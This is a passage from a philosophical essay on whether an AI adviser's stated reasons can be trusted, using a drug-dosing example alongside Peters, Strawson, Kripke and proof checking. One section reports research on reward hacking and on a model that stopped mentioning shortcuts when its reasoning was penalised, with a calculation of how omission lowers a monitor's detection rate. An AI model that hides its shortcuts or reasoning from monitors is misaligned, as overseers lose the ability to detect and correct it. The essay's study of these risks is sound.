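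An article of the same title in Discover magazine suggests that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying attention. They had also done worse on the problems than those who noticed it, so the results may not apply to everyone. But inattention alone wouldn't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. A better objection is that they may have compared the answers rather than the arguments. Anyone whose original answer was wrong was now defending the right one, which may have been easier to stick with.

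If Mercier and Sperber are right, people often accept each other's reasons because they have evaluated them as arguments, whether or not those reasons accurately describe what moved the speaker. This gives the parity argument some support. Mercier and Sperber (2019) observe that a mathematical proof is equally convincing to competent readers whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person. They also cite an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments the same way whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. By the same reasoning, the pharmacist can evaluate the argument that weak kidneys call for a lower dose regardless of whether a colleague or a machine produced it.

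This works well for logic problems, which contain everything a reader needs to judge them. It works less well in version B, where the argument depends on a drug interaction that the pharmacist can't check. Even a perfect argument wouldn't let her predict what the adviser will do for the next patient.

### Living up to a stated reason

The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that people often explain their past decisions wrongly. But Peters argues that human decisions can still be more transparent than a machine's, because giving a reason also affects what people do next. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than just conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. She knows this, so she has an incentive to apply the reason she gave.

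She can't change what caused her first decision, which was perhaps a dislike of the applicant's accent. But her statement can influence her later decisions and so become a more accurate account of how she decides. The same could happen to the pharmacist's colleague. After saying that he lowered the dose because of the patient's kidneys, he might check the kidneys next time and resist a doctor who thinks the dose looks high.

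Peters applies an idea from the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who has argued since the 1990s that people know their own minds partly by making what they say about themselves true. As children, we learn to take responsibility for keeping our words and actions consistent, which makes us easier for others to predict. If you say you believe it will rain, people expect you to agree when someone else says so, and they may tease you if you leave your umbrella at home. This resembles Brandom's account of commitment, but McGeer adds the psychological claim that people usually adjust their behaviour to fit what they have said.

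Peters points out that the original choice-blindness experiments didn't test this claim. They showed that people explained a choice they hadn't made, but not what those people did afterwards. In a follow-up study, people who saw the same faces again tended to pick the one they had given reasons for choosing, even though they had originally rejected it.

His best evidence is *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), in which Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 policies, then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers they were shown, while the others also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest.

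When people accepted a false answer, their views moved towards it. A few minutes later, compared with views on answers that people had corrected, these views had shifted by about 17 points on a 100-point scale among those who had only confirmed the false answer, and by about 26 points among those who had explained it. After a week, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original view, compared with 12% of unaltered answers. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated the findings.

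So giving reasons for a position seems to strengthen it. But Peters's argument requires people to apply the reason itself to new cases, which this finding doesn't show. Someone might defend national control of schools on the grounds that local councils waste money, then forget that reason when discussing hospitals. Strandberg and colleagues also measured survey answers, not behaviour, and they cite a study of faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues found no change in how people intended to vote, although the Swedish researchers had found one.

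Peters also argues that if stated reasons were a poor guide to later decisions, people would constantly accuse each other of inconsistency, which they don't. This is weaker evidence, because people often see too few of each other's decisions to notice inconsistencies; a rejected applicant, for example, usually sees only one decision.

Peters argues that explanation software has no comparable way to correct itself. The systems he discusses use one model to make decisions and another to explain them. Suppose a system that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explaining model gives age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who cited age might start to decide by age. Developers could force the deciding model to follow the explanations, but Peters thinks this would remove the complexity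 that made it accurate, so they might as well use the simpler explaining model by itself.

Peters makes a related point about expert intuition. A doctor may be unable to say why a patient worries her, but her hunch could come from rules she learned explicitly and practised until they became automatic. He contrasts this with a machine that finds its own correlations in data. The contrast applies less clearly to language models, because they learn from medical textbooks and human feedback.

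Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than AI explanations, and he concedes that nobody had directly compared how well the two predict decisions. He also doesn't demand full transparency. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that trust in AI-based science doesn't require it.

### Do language models act on the reasons they give?

Peters wasn't discussing language models. A chatbot can use the same network to make a recommendation and explain it, and the explanation stays in the conversation, where it can affect the next answer. So the feedback that Peters found missing is at least possible in a chatbot.

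We can test for it using a patient with healthy kidneys and a doctor's remark that the dose looks high. The hospital asks the adviser about this patient first in a new conversation, then after the adviser has cited weak kidneys as its reason for lowering another patient's dose, and finally in another new conversation. The table shows what four advisers would recommend.

| What guides the adviser | Before it states a reason | Later in the same conversation | In a new conversation |
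|---|---|---|---|
| The kidneys, from the start | Usual dose | Usual dose | Usual dose |
| The remark, whatever reason it states | Lower dose | Lower dose | Lower dose |
| The remark, until a stated reason takes over for that conversation | Lower dose | Usual dose | Lower dose |
| The remark, until a stated reason takes over for good | Lower dose | Usual dose | Usual dose |

The hospital needs the adviser's answer from before it stated a reason, because an adviser that follows its stated reason may have been following it all along. Peters's recruiter belongs in the last row. The hospital should also present the same reason in the conversation as a colleague's statement, to test whether it matters that the adviser gave the reason itself.

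Within a conversation, what a model has already written can strongly affect what it writes next. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models were told to choose secretly among ten numbered options, but they didn't settle on one, and their later answers were spread across all ten. Once a model had actually picked an option, its later preferences followed that choice in about 99% of continuations, and so did its explanations. This is a little like choice blindness, in that the model gave reasons for a preference that didn't exist until it answered.

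Models also seem to treat their own answers differently from others'. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when that answer was visible. When the researchers said the answer came from another model, this tendency disappeared, and the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). People in Trouche's experiments were also less critical of arguments they knew to be their own.

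But sticking to an answer can conflict with acting on the reason given for it. If the adviser keeps recommending a lower dose after learning that the patient's kidneys are healthy, it is sticking to its answer despite the reason it gave.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) comes closer to testing reasons. The researchers classified the rationales that four models gave for their decisions, then changed the relevant facts. When a model had appealed to expected value (weighing outcomes by how likely they are), its decision changed as predicted in 59% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and 88% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The other two models fell in between. So stated reasons often predict decisions. But the models gave this rationale at least 92% of the time at that stage, so it revealed little about how their policies differed. They also didn't mention some of the changes that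 substantially affected their decisions.

The outlook for new conversations is worse, because a stated reason can carry over only if software stores it or developers train on it. A model might still describe itself accurately if it knew its own tendencies, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic. Frontier models from three companies were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. The people in Morris's study, by contrast, knew more about their own choices than observers did. *Strangers to Themselves* also cites earlier studies in which models' stated preferences and values did predict their behaviour in particular settings.

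A model may have accurate information and still not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models moving around simple worlds described in text often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. An adviser could similarly represent a patient's kidneys as healthy and still lower the dose.

Developers might be able to supply some of the missing feedback through training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) asks a model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as one involving discrimination, then compares the description with the model's behaviour and rewards the model when the two match. This could make a model's stated reasons more reliable across conversations, but the pressure to be consistent would come from developers, not from the people to whom the model gave its reasons. Training could also achieve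 a match by changing the description instead of the behaviour. Either change would be an improvement for an overseer, but only a change in behaviour would be comparable to the recruiter living up to what she said.

### Which premise survives?

Premise 1 holds if we narrow it. People often miss influences they never treated as considerations, but they can be good at reporting how they weighed the ones they had in mind. Premise 2 is true only if accepting a reason includes holding the speaker to it. The pharmacist may take her colleague's word about the kidneys, but she will object if he later ignores the fact that a patient's kidneys are healthy, and she can expect her objection to affect what he does after that.

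Premise 3 is the weakest. A model can be consistent within a conversation, but there is little evidence yet that stating a reason makes it act on that reason in the next one. This difference should matter to anyone who relies on the adviser for more than one patient, but it needn't be permanent. If the hospital kept a record of the adviser's reasons and showed it to the adviser in later conversations, it could use the case of the patient with healthy kidneys to test whether the record changed the advice.

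## What does correcting a machine's reasoning assume, and what does it achieve?

When the pharmacist in version A points out that the laboratory reported a creatinine level of 82, not 182, the adviser withdraws its advice to lower the dose. She corrects the adviser as she might correct a colleague. She could instead have reported the error to the hospital's software team, who would have treated the adviser as a device to repair. They might have found that it was reading the vertical line beside each figure as a 1, and changed the layout of the reports.

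A repair works on the causes of an error. The engineers don't need the adviser to understand the new layout, as long as it stops misreading the figures. Correcting a reasoner means giving it a consideration and expecting it to work out what follows. This can achieve more than a repair, because a colleague who learns that he misread a figure will also reconsider the second drug he adjusted because of it, without being told. But this kind of correction assumes that the reasoner can respond to the consideration.

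### Managing someone and engaging with them

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes to people. We usually take the participant attitude, in which we engage with people and react to what their behaviour shows about them. You resent someone treading on your hand out of spite, for example, but probably not if he slipped. When we take the objective attitude, we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give people with serious mental illnesses and very young children as examples. We don't resent what they do, because we don't think it shows a lack of good will.

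Some excuses leave the participant attitude in place. According to the Open University, Strawson holds that we can excuse an action without changing how we see the person, or excuse the person, either temporarily or because of who they are. If a colleague misreads 82 as 182 because the print is smudged, the pharmacist excuses the mistake and still treats him as a colleague. But if she thinks the adviser is the wrong kind of thing to hold responsible, she excuses everything it does.

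Strawson thought that if you take a wholly objective attitude towards someone, you can't resent him and can only pretend to reason with him, though you can still talk to him and even negotiate. So if the pharmacist sees the adviser as a device, it may seem that she never really argued with it about the 82.

But the participant attitude includes both resenting and arguing, and these don't require the same capacities in the other party. Resentment is a response to ill will, so it would be odd to resent the adviser for misreading a figure. Arguing with something requires only that it can take in a reason and adjust the conclusions that depend on it. In people these capacities usually go together, since anyone who can follow an argument about a dose can also be careless or spiteful about one, but a machine might have one without the other. The pharmacist can therefore give the adviser a reason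 without blaming it, then check whether it also changes the dose of the second drug. If it does, giving the reason achieved something that an instruction to change the first dose would not have.

McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as giving a consequentialist defence of responsibility, in which the effects of holding people responsible justify the practice. If we defend engagement in the same way, whether we should engage with a model depends on what doing so achieves.

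### The argument from learners

Strawson thought parents have to combine his two attitudes, because a young child can't yet take full part in human relationships but is gradually becoming able to. The mixture shifts in one direction as the child grows up.

Suppose a five-year-old says that a balloon is heavier than a stone "because it's bigger". Her father could just tell her she is wrong, but if he asks her to hold one in each hand, he treats what she said as a reason, though a bad one, and shows her what sort of thing counts against it. She may have only a vague idea of what "because" commits her to, and she learns this partly from adults responding as if she had meant it.

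Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that teaching has to begin with training, since a beginner doesn't yet understand explanations. His German word for this training, *Abrichtung*, usually refers to training animals. In one of his examples, a pupil learns to add two repeatedly but, after reaching 1000, writes 1004 and 1008 and thinks he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule, but he could misapply that too. At some point the pupil has to share the teacher's sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

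The philosopher Meredith Williams, in *Normative Naturalism*, calls this sense a bedrock of "normative similarity judgments" on which more sophisticated uses of language rest. She thinks its role is clearest when a child is first learning to talk or do arithmetic. Training causes the child to respond in certain ways, but because the teacher already knows the practice, those responses can be right or wrong before the child can say why. On this view, people who are already in the space of reasons help children enter it.

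It also offers a solution to a puzzle in lecture notes from the University of Warwick. If teaching were only an exchange of statements, a pupil would need to know the teacher's language before learning it, so nobody could learn a first language.

Williams's account is about learning language and arithmetic, but we can extend it to reasons. Adults treat a child's poor reasons as reasons before she fully understands what a reason is, and this helps her learn to give good ones. So it can make sense to treat what a speaker says as a reason before she is a competent reasoner. People who hesitate to argue with a machine because it may not be a genuine reasoner might be setting a requirement that no child could meet when first learning to give reasons.

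The argument has a gap, because the father's question about the balloon works because of what the child brings to it, including natural reactions she shares with him. Repeatedly asking the same question of an animal that lacks those reactions would not make it a reasoner. Some readers of Wittgenstein also doubt that learning is essentially an initiation into social norms, and they would say the father's attitude explains less. At most, the argument justifies treating a learner's words as reasons provisionally, while there is evidence that doing so is changing the learner. To apply it to a model, we need to know what correcting the model changes.

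### What happens to a correction?

A correction made in conversation can take effect immediately but, like a reason the model has stated, it is lost when the conversation ends unless software stores it. A pharmacist who corrects the same misreading every morning works with the adviser but does not teach it anything. In Strawson's terms, the mixture of attitudes cannot shift over time, because the adviser starts every conversation at the same point.

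The hospital could store an instruction for the adviser to check creatinine figures against the original report. Like a notice above a colleague's desk, this might prevent many errors without making the adviser any better at noticing misread figures elsewhere.

Lasting changes to the model itself require training, but training often leaves out the reason for a correction. The pharmacist might write that the creatinine level is 82, so the kidneys are fine and the dose should stay as it was. If developers reduce this to a low score for the adviser's answer, the score contains no information about creatinine. Several changes to the model might have earned a higher score, and training could produce any of them. The adviser could become better at reading figures, or just less willing to recommend lower doses.

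The person who tells the child about the balloon gives a reason and has a lasting influence at the same time. For a model, the two are often separate, because a reason given in conversation may have no lasting effect, while training can change the model lastingly without giving it a reason. Developers can narrow this gap by training on the text of the correction as well as the score, but they still have to check whether the model learned the intended lesson.

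The comparison with children also understates what a model can do when it is first released. By then it has already learned from an enormous amount of writing, including many arguments and corrections. Its reasons might deserve to be taken seriously because it can already defend them, rather than because it might learn to.

### How well do models defend their reasons?

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, using moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. They scored how well each model defended its verdict, not the verdict itself.

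Their method relies on work by the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues, who catalogued common types of argument and matched each with critical questions that could defeat it. The adviser's recommendation is what Walton called a practical inference. It starts from the goal of avoiding harm to the patient and proposes a lower dose as a way to achieve it. The critical questions for this type are whether the action would interfere with other goals and whether there is a better alternative. So the pharmacist should ask whether a lower dose could fail to clear the infection, and whether she could leave more time between doses instead. If the adviser had cited an expert's opinion, she should ask whether other experts agree. The questions used to test a model's justification therefore depend on the type of argument it gives.

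Nine models responded to 200 dilemmas. The researchers separately tested the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict and the justification it wrote afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they could test only the justifications because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in each text and adapted the critical questions to the dilemma, and the model being tested answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged each defence by the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria, which ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and together sufficient to support the conclusion. Each judge scored 3,389 defences, for a total of 6,778 scores.

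The models' defences were mostly good. Their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 means a defence partly meets the criteria and 1 means it fully meets them. The judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of cases, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of these. The answers were almost always relevant. Defences that failed usually didn't give enough support for the conclusion.

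Defences with poor grounds were about as long as the others but used more hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", about 13 per thousand words compared with 9. Only 2.1% of the scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, the model kept its conclusion and qualified the claim that the judge had questioned.

Hedging like this can make a model hard to correct. Suppose the adviser writes that reduced kidney function requires a lower dose, then, after the pharmacist's question, that a lower dose "may be worth considering". It has neither defended the claim nor withdrawn it, so the pharmacist can't tell whether her question made any difference. Henselmans and colleagues cite Walton and Erik Krabbe's point that discussion becomes pointless if a speaker avoids commitment whenever things get difficult or never retracts anything.

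But some of the hedging may have been justified. A good question about a real dilemma should make a thoughtful person less certain, and the scoring couldn't distinguish such doubt from evasion. The researchers also searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", but 96.7% contained none, so the search didn't show whether the hedging was justified. This would be easier to judge in version A, where the laboratory report shows that the adviser should withdraw its claim.

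The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their later justifications, with a difference of at most 0.037 on the 0–1 scale for any criterion. This is surprising if we think of a justification as a polished version written for an audience. The reasoning may have done better because it covers difficulties and trade-offs that the justification leaves out. The comparison also favoured the reasoning, because the researchers had to show the model its reasoning again to ask about it. The model could therefore see both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending that.

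The type of argument changed between the reasoning and the justification in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, while arguments that weighed actions against values became less common. If a model reasons that a promise matters and then justifies its verdict by the likely consequences, someone who refutes the claim about consequences may not address the model's original reason. But a single model classified all the texts, and some of the changes could be due to inconsistent classification.

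Another limitation is that language models judged the defences. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed the disagreements, but both judges could make the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own defences. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, because it had the highest failure rate, 54.8%, and on the criterion where it did worst, GPT-5.4 failed it about as often as it failed itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the providers supplied only a summary of the reasoning. Some of Llama 3.3's failures may have come from formatting problems.

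As in version C, even a perfect defence wouldn't show that the argument had produced the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues also note that the same models had failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent when they acted as agents, so a model can defend a position well without keeping to it.

### Rewarding each correct step

Developers can correct reasoning during training, before anyone argues with the model. The simplest method is to reward only the final result, but this can reinforce a bad reason that happens to work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so each reward reinforced running right, and the agent learned to do that instead of looking for the coin.

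Step-by-step supervision assesses the working as well. The best-known early study is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct:

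score = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

A solution with ten steps at 0.99 each scores about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18, even though the other nine steps are good. The researchers used the scores to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% when they used a scorer trained on final answers. They didn't use the scores to retrain the model that wrote the solutions, but developers can do this by rewarding it for each correct step.

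An earlier DeepMind study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as giving feedback on steps. But feedback on steps, or a model trained to imitate it, was needed to reduce the number of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning. This difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

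Paying people to label steps is expensive, so later researchers automated the labelling. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) had a model complete a solution several times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer. This measures whether a step is promising, which isn't quite the same as whether it is correct. If the model's completions usually work around a mistake without mentioning it, the mistaken step can still score highly.

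DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes further problems. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and models learned to exploit a trained scorer. They mainly rewarded correct final answers instead. Later that year, DeepSeek returned to checking the reasoning itself with *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, so the developers trained one model to find gaps in proofs and used its scores to train another to write proofs.

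Lightman and colleagues thought that step-by-step supervision could also make models safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. This is plausible when a model can't solve a problem without writing out its steps, because correcting the steps then corrects what produces the answer. But models can also write steps they don't need and leave out influences that affect their answers. In those cases, rewarding better steps may improve the written reasoning without changing how the model reaches its answer.

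### Correcting the wording instead of the reason

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a reward without doing the intended task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

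Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

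If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would take 126 in the same number of solutions at the end. The number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have mistakenly thought that the penalty was working very well.

The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because such words stayed about as frequent in a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have come from ordinary training. This was one small run on a model that Google did not release. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to overseers, though less so than before.

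Other accidents have had less obvious effects. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally graded chains of thought during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well overseers could monitor the models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agrees and calls the evidence moderately strong, but points out that the tests could have missed a rare change, such as a model no longer mentioning a harmful goal that it had previously mentioned in one out of every thousand affected cases.

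Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts, so it gave the model a direct incentive to stop writing about them. At OpenAI, the affected scorer could see the reasoning but wasn't necessarily influenced by it, and OpenAI used that scorer in only 1.5% of the training examples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A sustained penalty for mentioning something could teach a model not to mention it, even though a small amount of accidental grading may do little harm.

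A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward g, a monitor detects it with probability d, and the penalty for detection is F. On average, the shortcut pays whenever

g > d × F

If g is 1 and F is 4, shortcuts produce a net gain on average only when the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of them. A monitor that catches half makes them a net loss. But if the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, the model can reduce d by leaving things out. Once d falls to 0.1, the expected penalty is only 0.4, which is less than the gain from the shortcut. Training can therefore favour the omission even if nobody intended it.

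Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that incentives like this can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, rather than as evidence of what people want. Treating a rule as an obstacle gives a model no reason to avoid shortcuts that the rule's authors hadn't thought of, whereas treating it as evidence would.

The same thing could happen to the hospital's adviser. Suppose it often writes in its chain of thought that it is lowering a dose because a doctor said the dose looks high. The developers want it to follow the evidence about the patient instead, so they penalise it for mentioning the doctor's remark. The table shows two possible results, along with what might happen if they rewarded the adviser for mentioning the remark.

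| Training | Does the remark still change the dose? | Does the reasoning mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | Often |
| The penalty corrects the reason | No | No |
| The penalty corrects only the wording | Yes | No |
| A reward for mentioning the remark | Yes | Nearly always |

An overseer who reads only the reasoning can't tell the second row from the third, because the doctor's remark doesn't appear in the reasoning in either row. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to remove the remark from the prompt and see whether the dose changes.

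The last row resembles an experiment in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to acknowledge hints that had influenced it, then trained it on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high reward. After this training, 6% of its responses followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% when the model had not first been taught to acknowledge hints. They also tried teaching a model to resist hints, but after the reward training, 99% of its responses followed a hint without acknowledging it.

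The researchers corrected how the model reported its reasons, but not the reasons themselves. The model still followed hints to wrong answers, but it usually admitted doing so. This can be more valuable to an overseer than reasoning that looks faultless, because people can fix a fault they can see, though the pharmacist would still get bad advice until they did.

The developers could correct the reason itself by leaving the adviser's wording alone and training the adviser on pairs of prompts that differ only in the doctor's remark, rewarding it when the dose depends on the patient's condition in both. They would then need to test it with remarks that weren't in the training data, because an adviser that has learned to ignore "looks high" might still lower the dose when a doctor writes "seems a lot".

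## How does a community judge reasoning that no one has yet checked?

An adviser trained to ignore the remark that a dose "looks high" might have learned to disregard doctors' opinions, or only those two words. Its answers during training fit both rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that a person's past answers also fit more than one rule, even when the rule is as simple as addition.

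### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that until now you have meant "quus" by "plus", where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as addition, so what fact about you shows that you meant addition?

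Saying that you learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Saying that you were always disposed to answer 125 doesn't help either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, so what someone would answer doesn't settle what she ought to answer. Kripke concluded that nothing in a person's head or past behaviour fixes which rule she is following.

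Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was to ask when other people may say that someone means addition by "plus". A teacher says that a child can add once his answers agree with hers often enough, and she corrects him if he answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57. If we consider a person alone, whatever seems right to her is right. Within a community, we can distinguish her correct answers from those that only seem correct to her, because other people's answers mostly agree and they can object to hers.

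But agreement can't be what makes an answer correct, because a whole community can be wrong. If everyone forgot to carry the 1 and answered 115, 68 + 57 would still be 125. Paul Boghossian made a similar objection in 1989, noting that a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night will probably fool everyone who sees it.

Kripke denied that majority agreement makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57. On his account, agreement makes the practice of adding possible, but a community can still be wrong by its own standards, and one member can show the others their mistake using methods they already accept. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, who can ask what shows that the community means addition, since it too has done only finitely many sums. Many philosophers reject Kripke's conclusion, and others doubt that Wittgenstein held it. Even if they are right, a reasoner's confidence that she is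 following a rule doesn't show that she is.

### When is agreement worth having?

People may agree because they are right or because dissenters have learned to keep quiet. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions for a community's judgement to count as knowledge. The community must have recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. It must respond to that criticism, so that its beliefs change over time. Critics and those they criticise must share some public standards, or neither could show the other to be wrong. Members must also have equal intellectual authority, so that no view wins because its supporters are powerful. Longino later called this equality "tempered", because expertise should carry some weight.

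A hospital might let junior pharmacists report doubts about the adviser but never read the reports. It would then allow criticism without responding to it, and the absence of open disagreement would be poor evidence that the adviser was reliable. A community that meets all four conditions can still be wrong, but the claims it accepts have survived serious attempts to refute them.

### Proof as a social process

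A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone thinks of it, but someone still has to find out which. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. A mathematician sketches a proof to a colleague. If the colleague finds it plausible, the mathematician writes it up and referees read it. After publication, other people simplify the proof, generalise it and use the theorem in their own work, where an error is likely to cause trouble eventually.

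De Millo and colleagues opposed a plan to prove formally that computer programs work. They thought such proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them or tell a friend about them. Without that social process, they argued, people would have little reason to believe the proofs.

Mathematicians can also accept a proof without having read all of it. In Vice's 2019 interview *Um teórico de números teme que toda a matemática já publicada esteja*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said he believed that no human, living or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had accepted the proof anyway, and Buzzard worried that people were relying on senior colleagues to know which results were sound.

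The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different problem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, then checked these using more than a thousand hours of computer time. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read it through and see that it worked, but nobody could do that with Appel and Haken's proof.

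Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. When Simon's proof is too long for anyone else to follow, he vouches for the result, and they write "Simon says" in place of the missing steps. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was a better justification because we have evidence that computers are reliable, but he concluded that this makes our knowledge of the four-color theorem partly empirical. Tyler Burge later disputed that conclusion. In version B of the dosing case, where the adviser cites an unconfirmed drug interaction, a pharmacist who simply takes its word is in the Martians' position unless she has similar evidence that the adviser is reliable.

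### A proof in limbo

In August 2012, the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages of papers that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c when a + b = c. He had invented so much new theory that few specialists could follow the proof. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto for a week and then wrote that one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that small changes could not fix. Mochizuki replied that they had treated distinct copies of mathematical objects as the same and had misunderstood his theory. A journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision.

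Capable people checked Mochizuki's proof and reached opposite conclusions, so it is disputed rather than unchecked. In Longino's terms, there were venues for criticism, and Mochizuki responded to it. But the two sides shared too few standards for either to convince the other, and a journal's approval couldn't supply the missing standards.

In Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons, a speaker is entitled to her claim until someone has grounds to doubt it. Mathematicians are stricter about announced proofs of famous problems. An announcement earns the author a hearing, but it doesn't yet entitle others to cite the result as a theorem. They can still write "if the abc conjecture is true, then …", which commits them only to the inference. Once the proof is accepted, they can build on the result without the "if".

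Even provisional approval can be premature. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI exercise in which one attempt seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticised it.

Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* mentions that some people have proposed using a computer check to try to settle the abc dispute. Success would be more decisive than failure. If a checker accepted a proof of the right statement, the conjecture would be true whatever anyone thought of Corollary 3.12. But if translating Mochizuki's papers for the checker got stuck at that step, his supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood it too.

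### A proof checked before people understood it

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the stages came in almost the reverse order from the one De Millo and colleagues had described. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in a stated position, and the task is to find out whether any setting satisfies them all. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some fixed c > 0, every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps.

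OpenAI's model found a method that takes about 2<sup>n × f(n)</sup> steps, where f(n) is a constant times log log n / √(log n). As n grows, f(n) shrinks towards zero, though very slowly, so it eventually falls below any c you choose, which makes the hypothesis false.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What was available |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a proof | Arguments inside two companies |
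| 17 October | OpenAI checked its proof with the program Lean | A machine-checked proof that outsiders couldn't see |
| 26 October | Both companies announced their results | Proofs that anyone could read |
| By 28 October | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs | Arguments that specialists could follow more easily |

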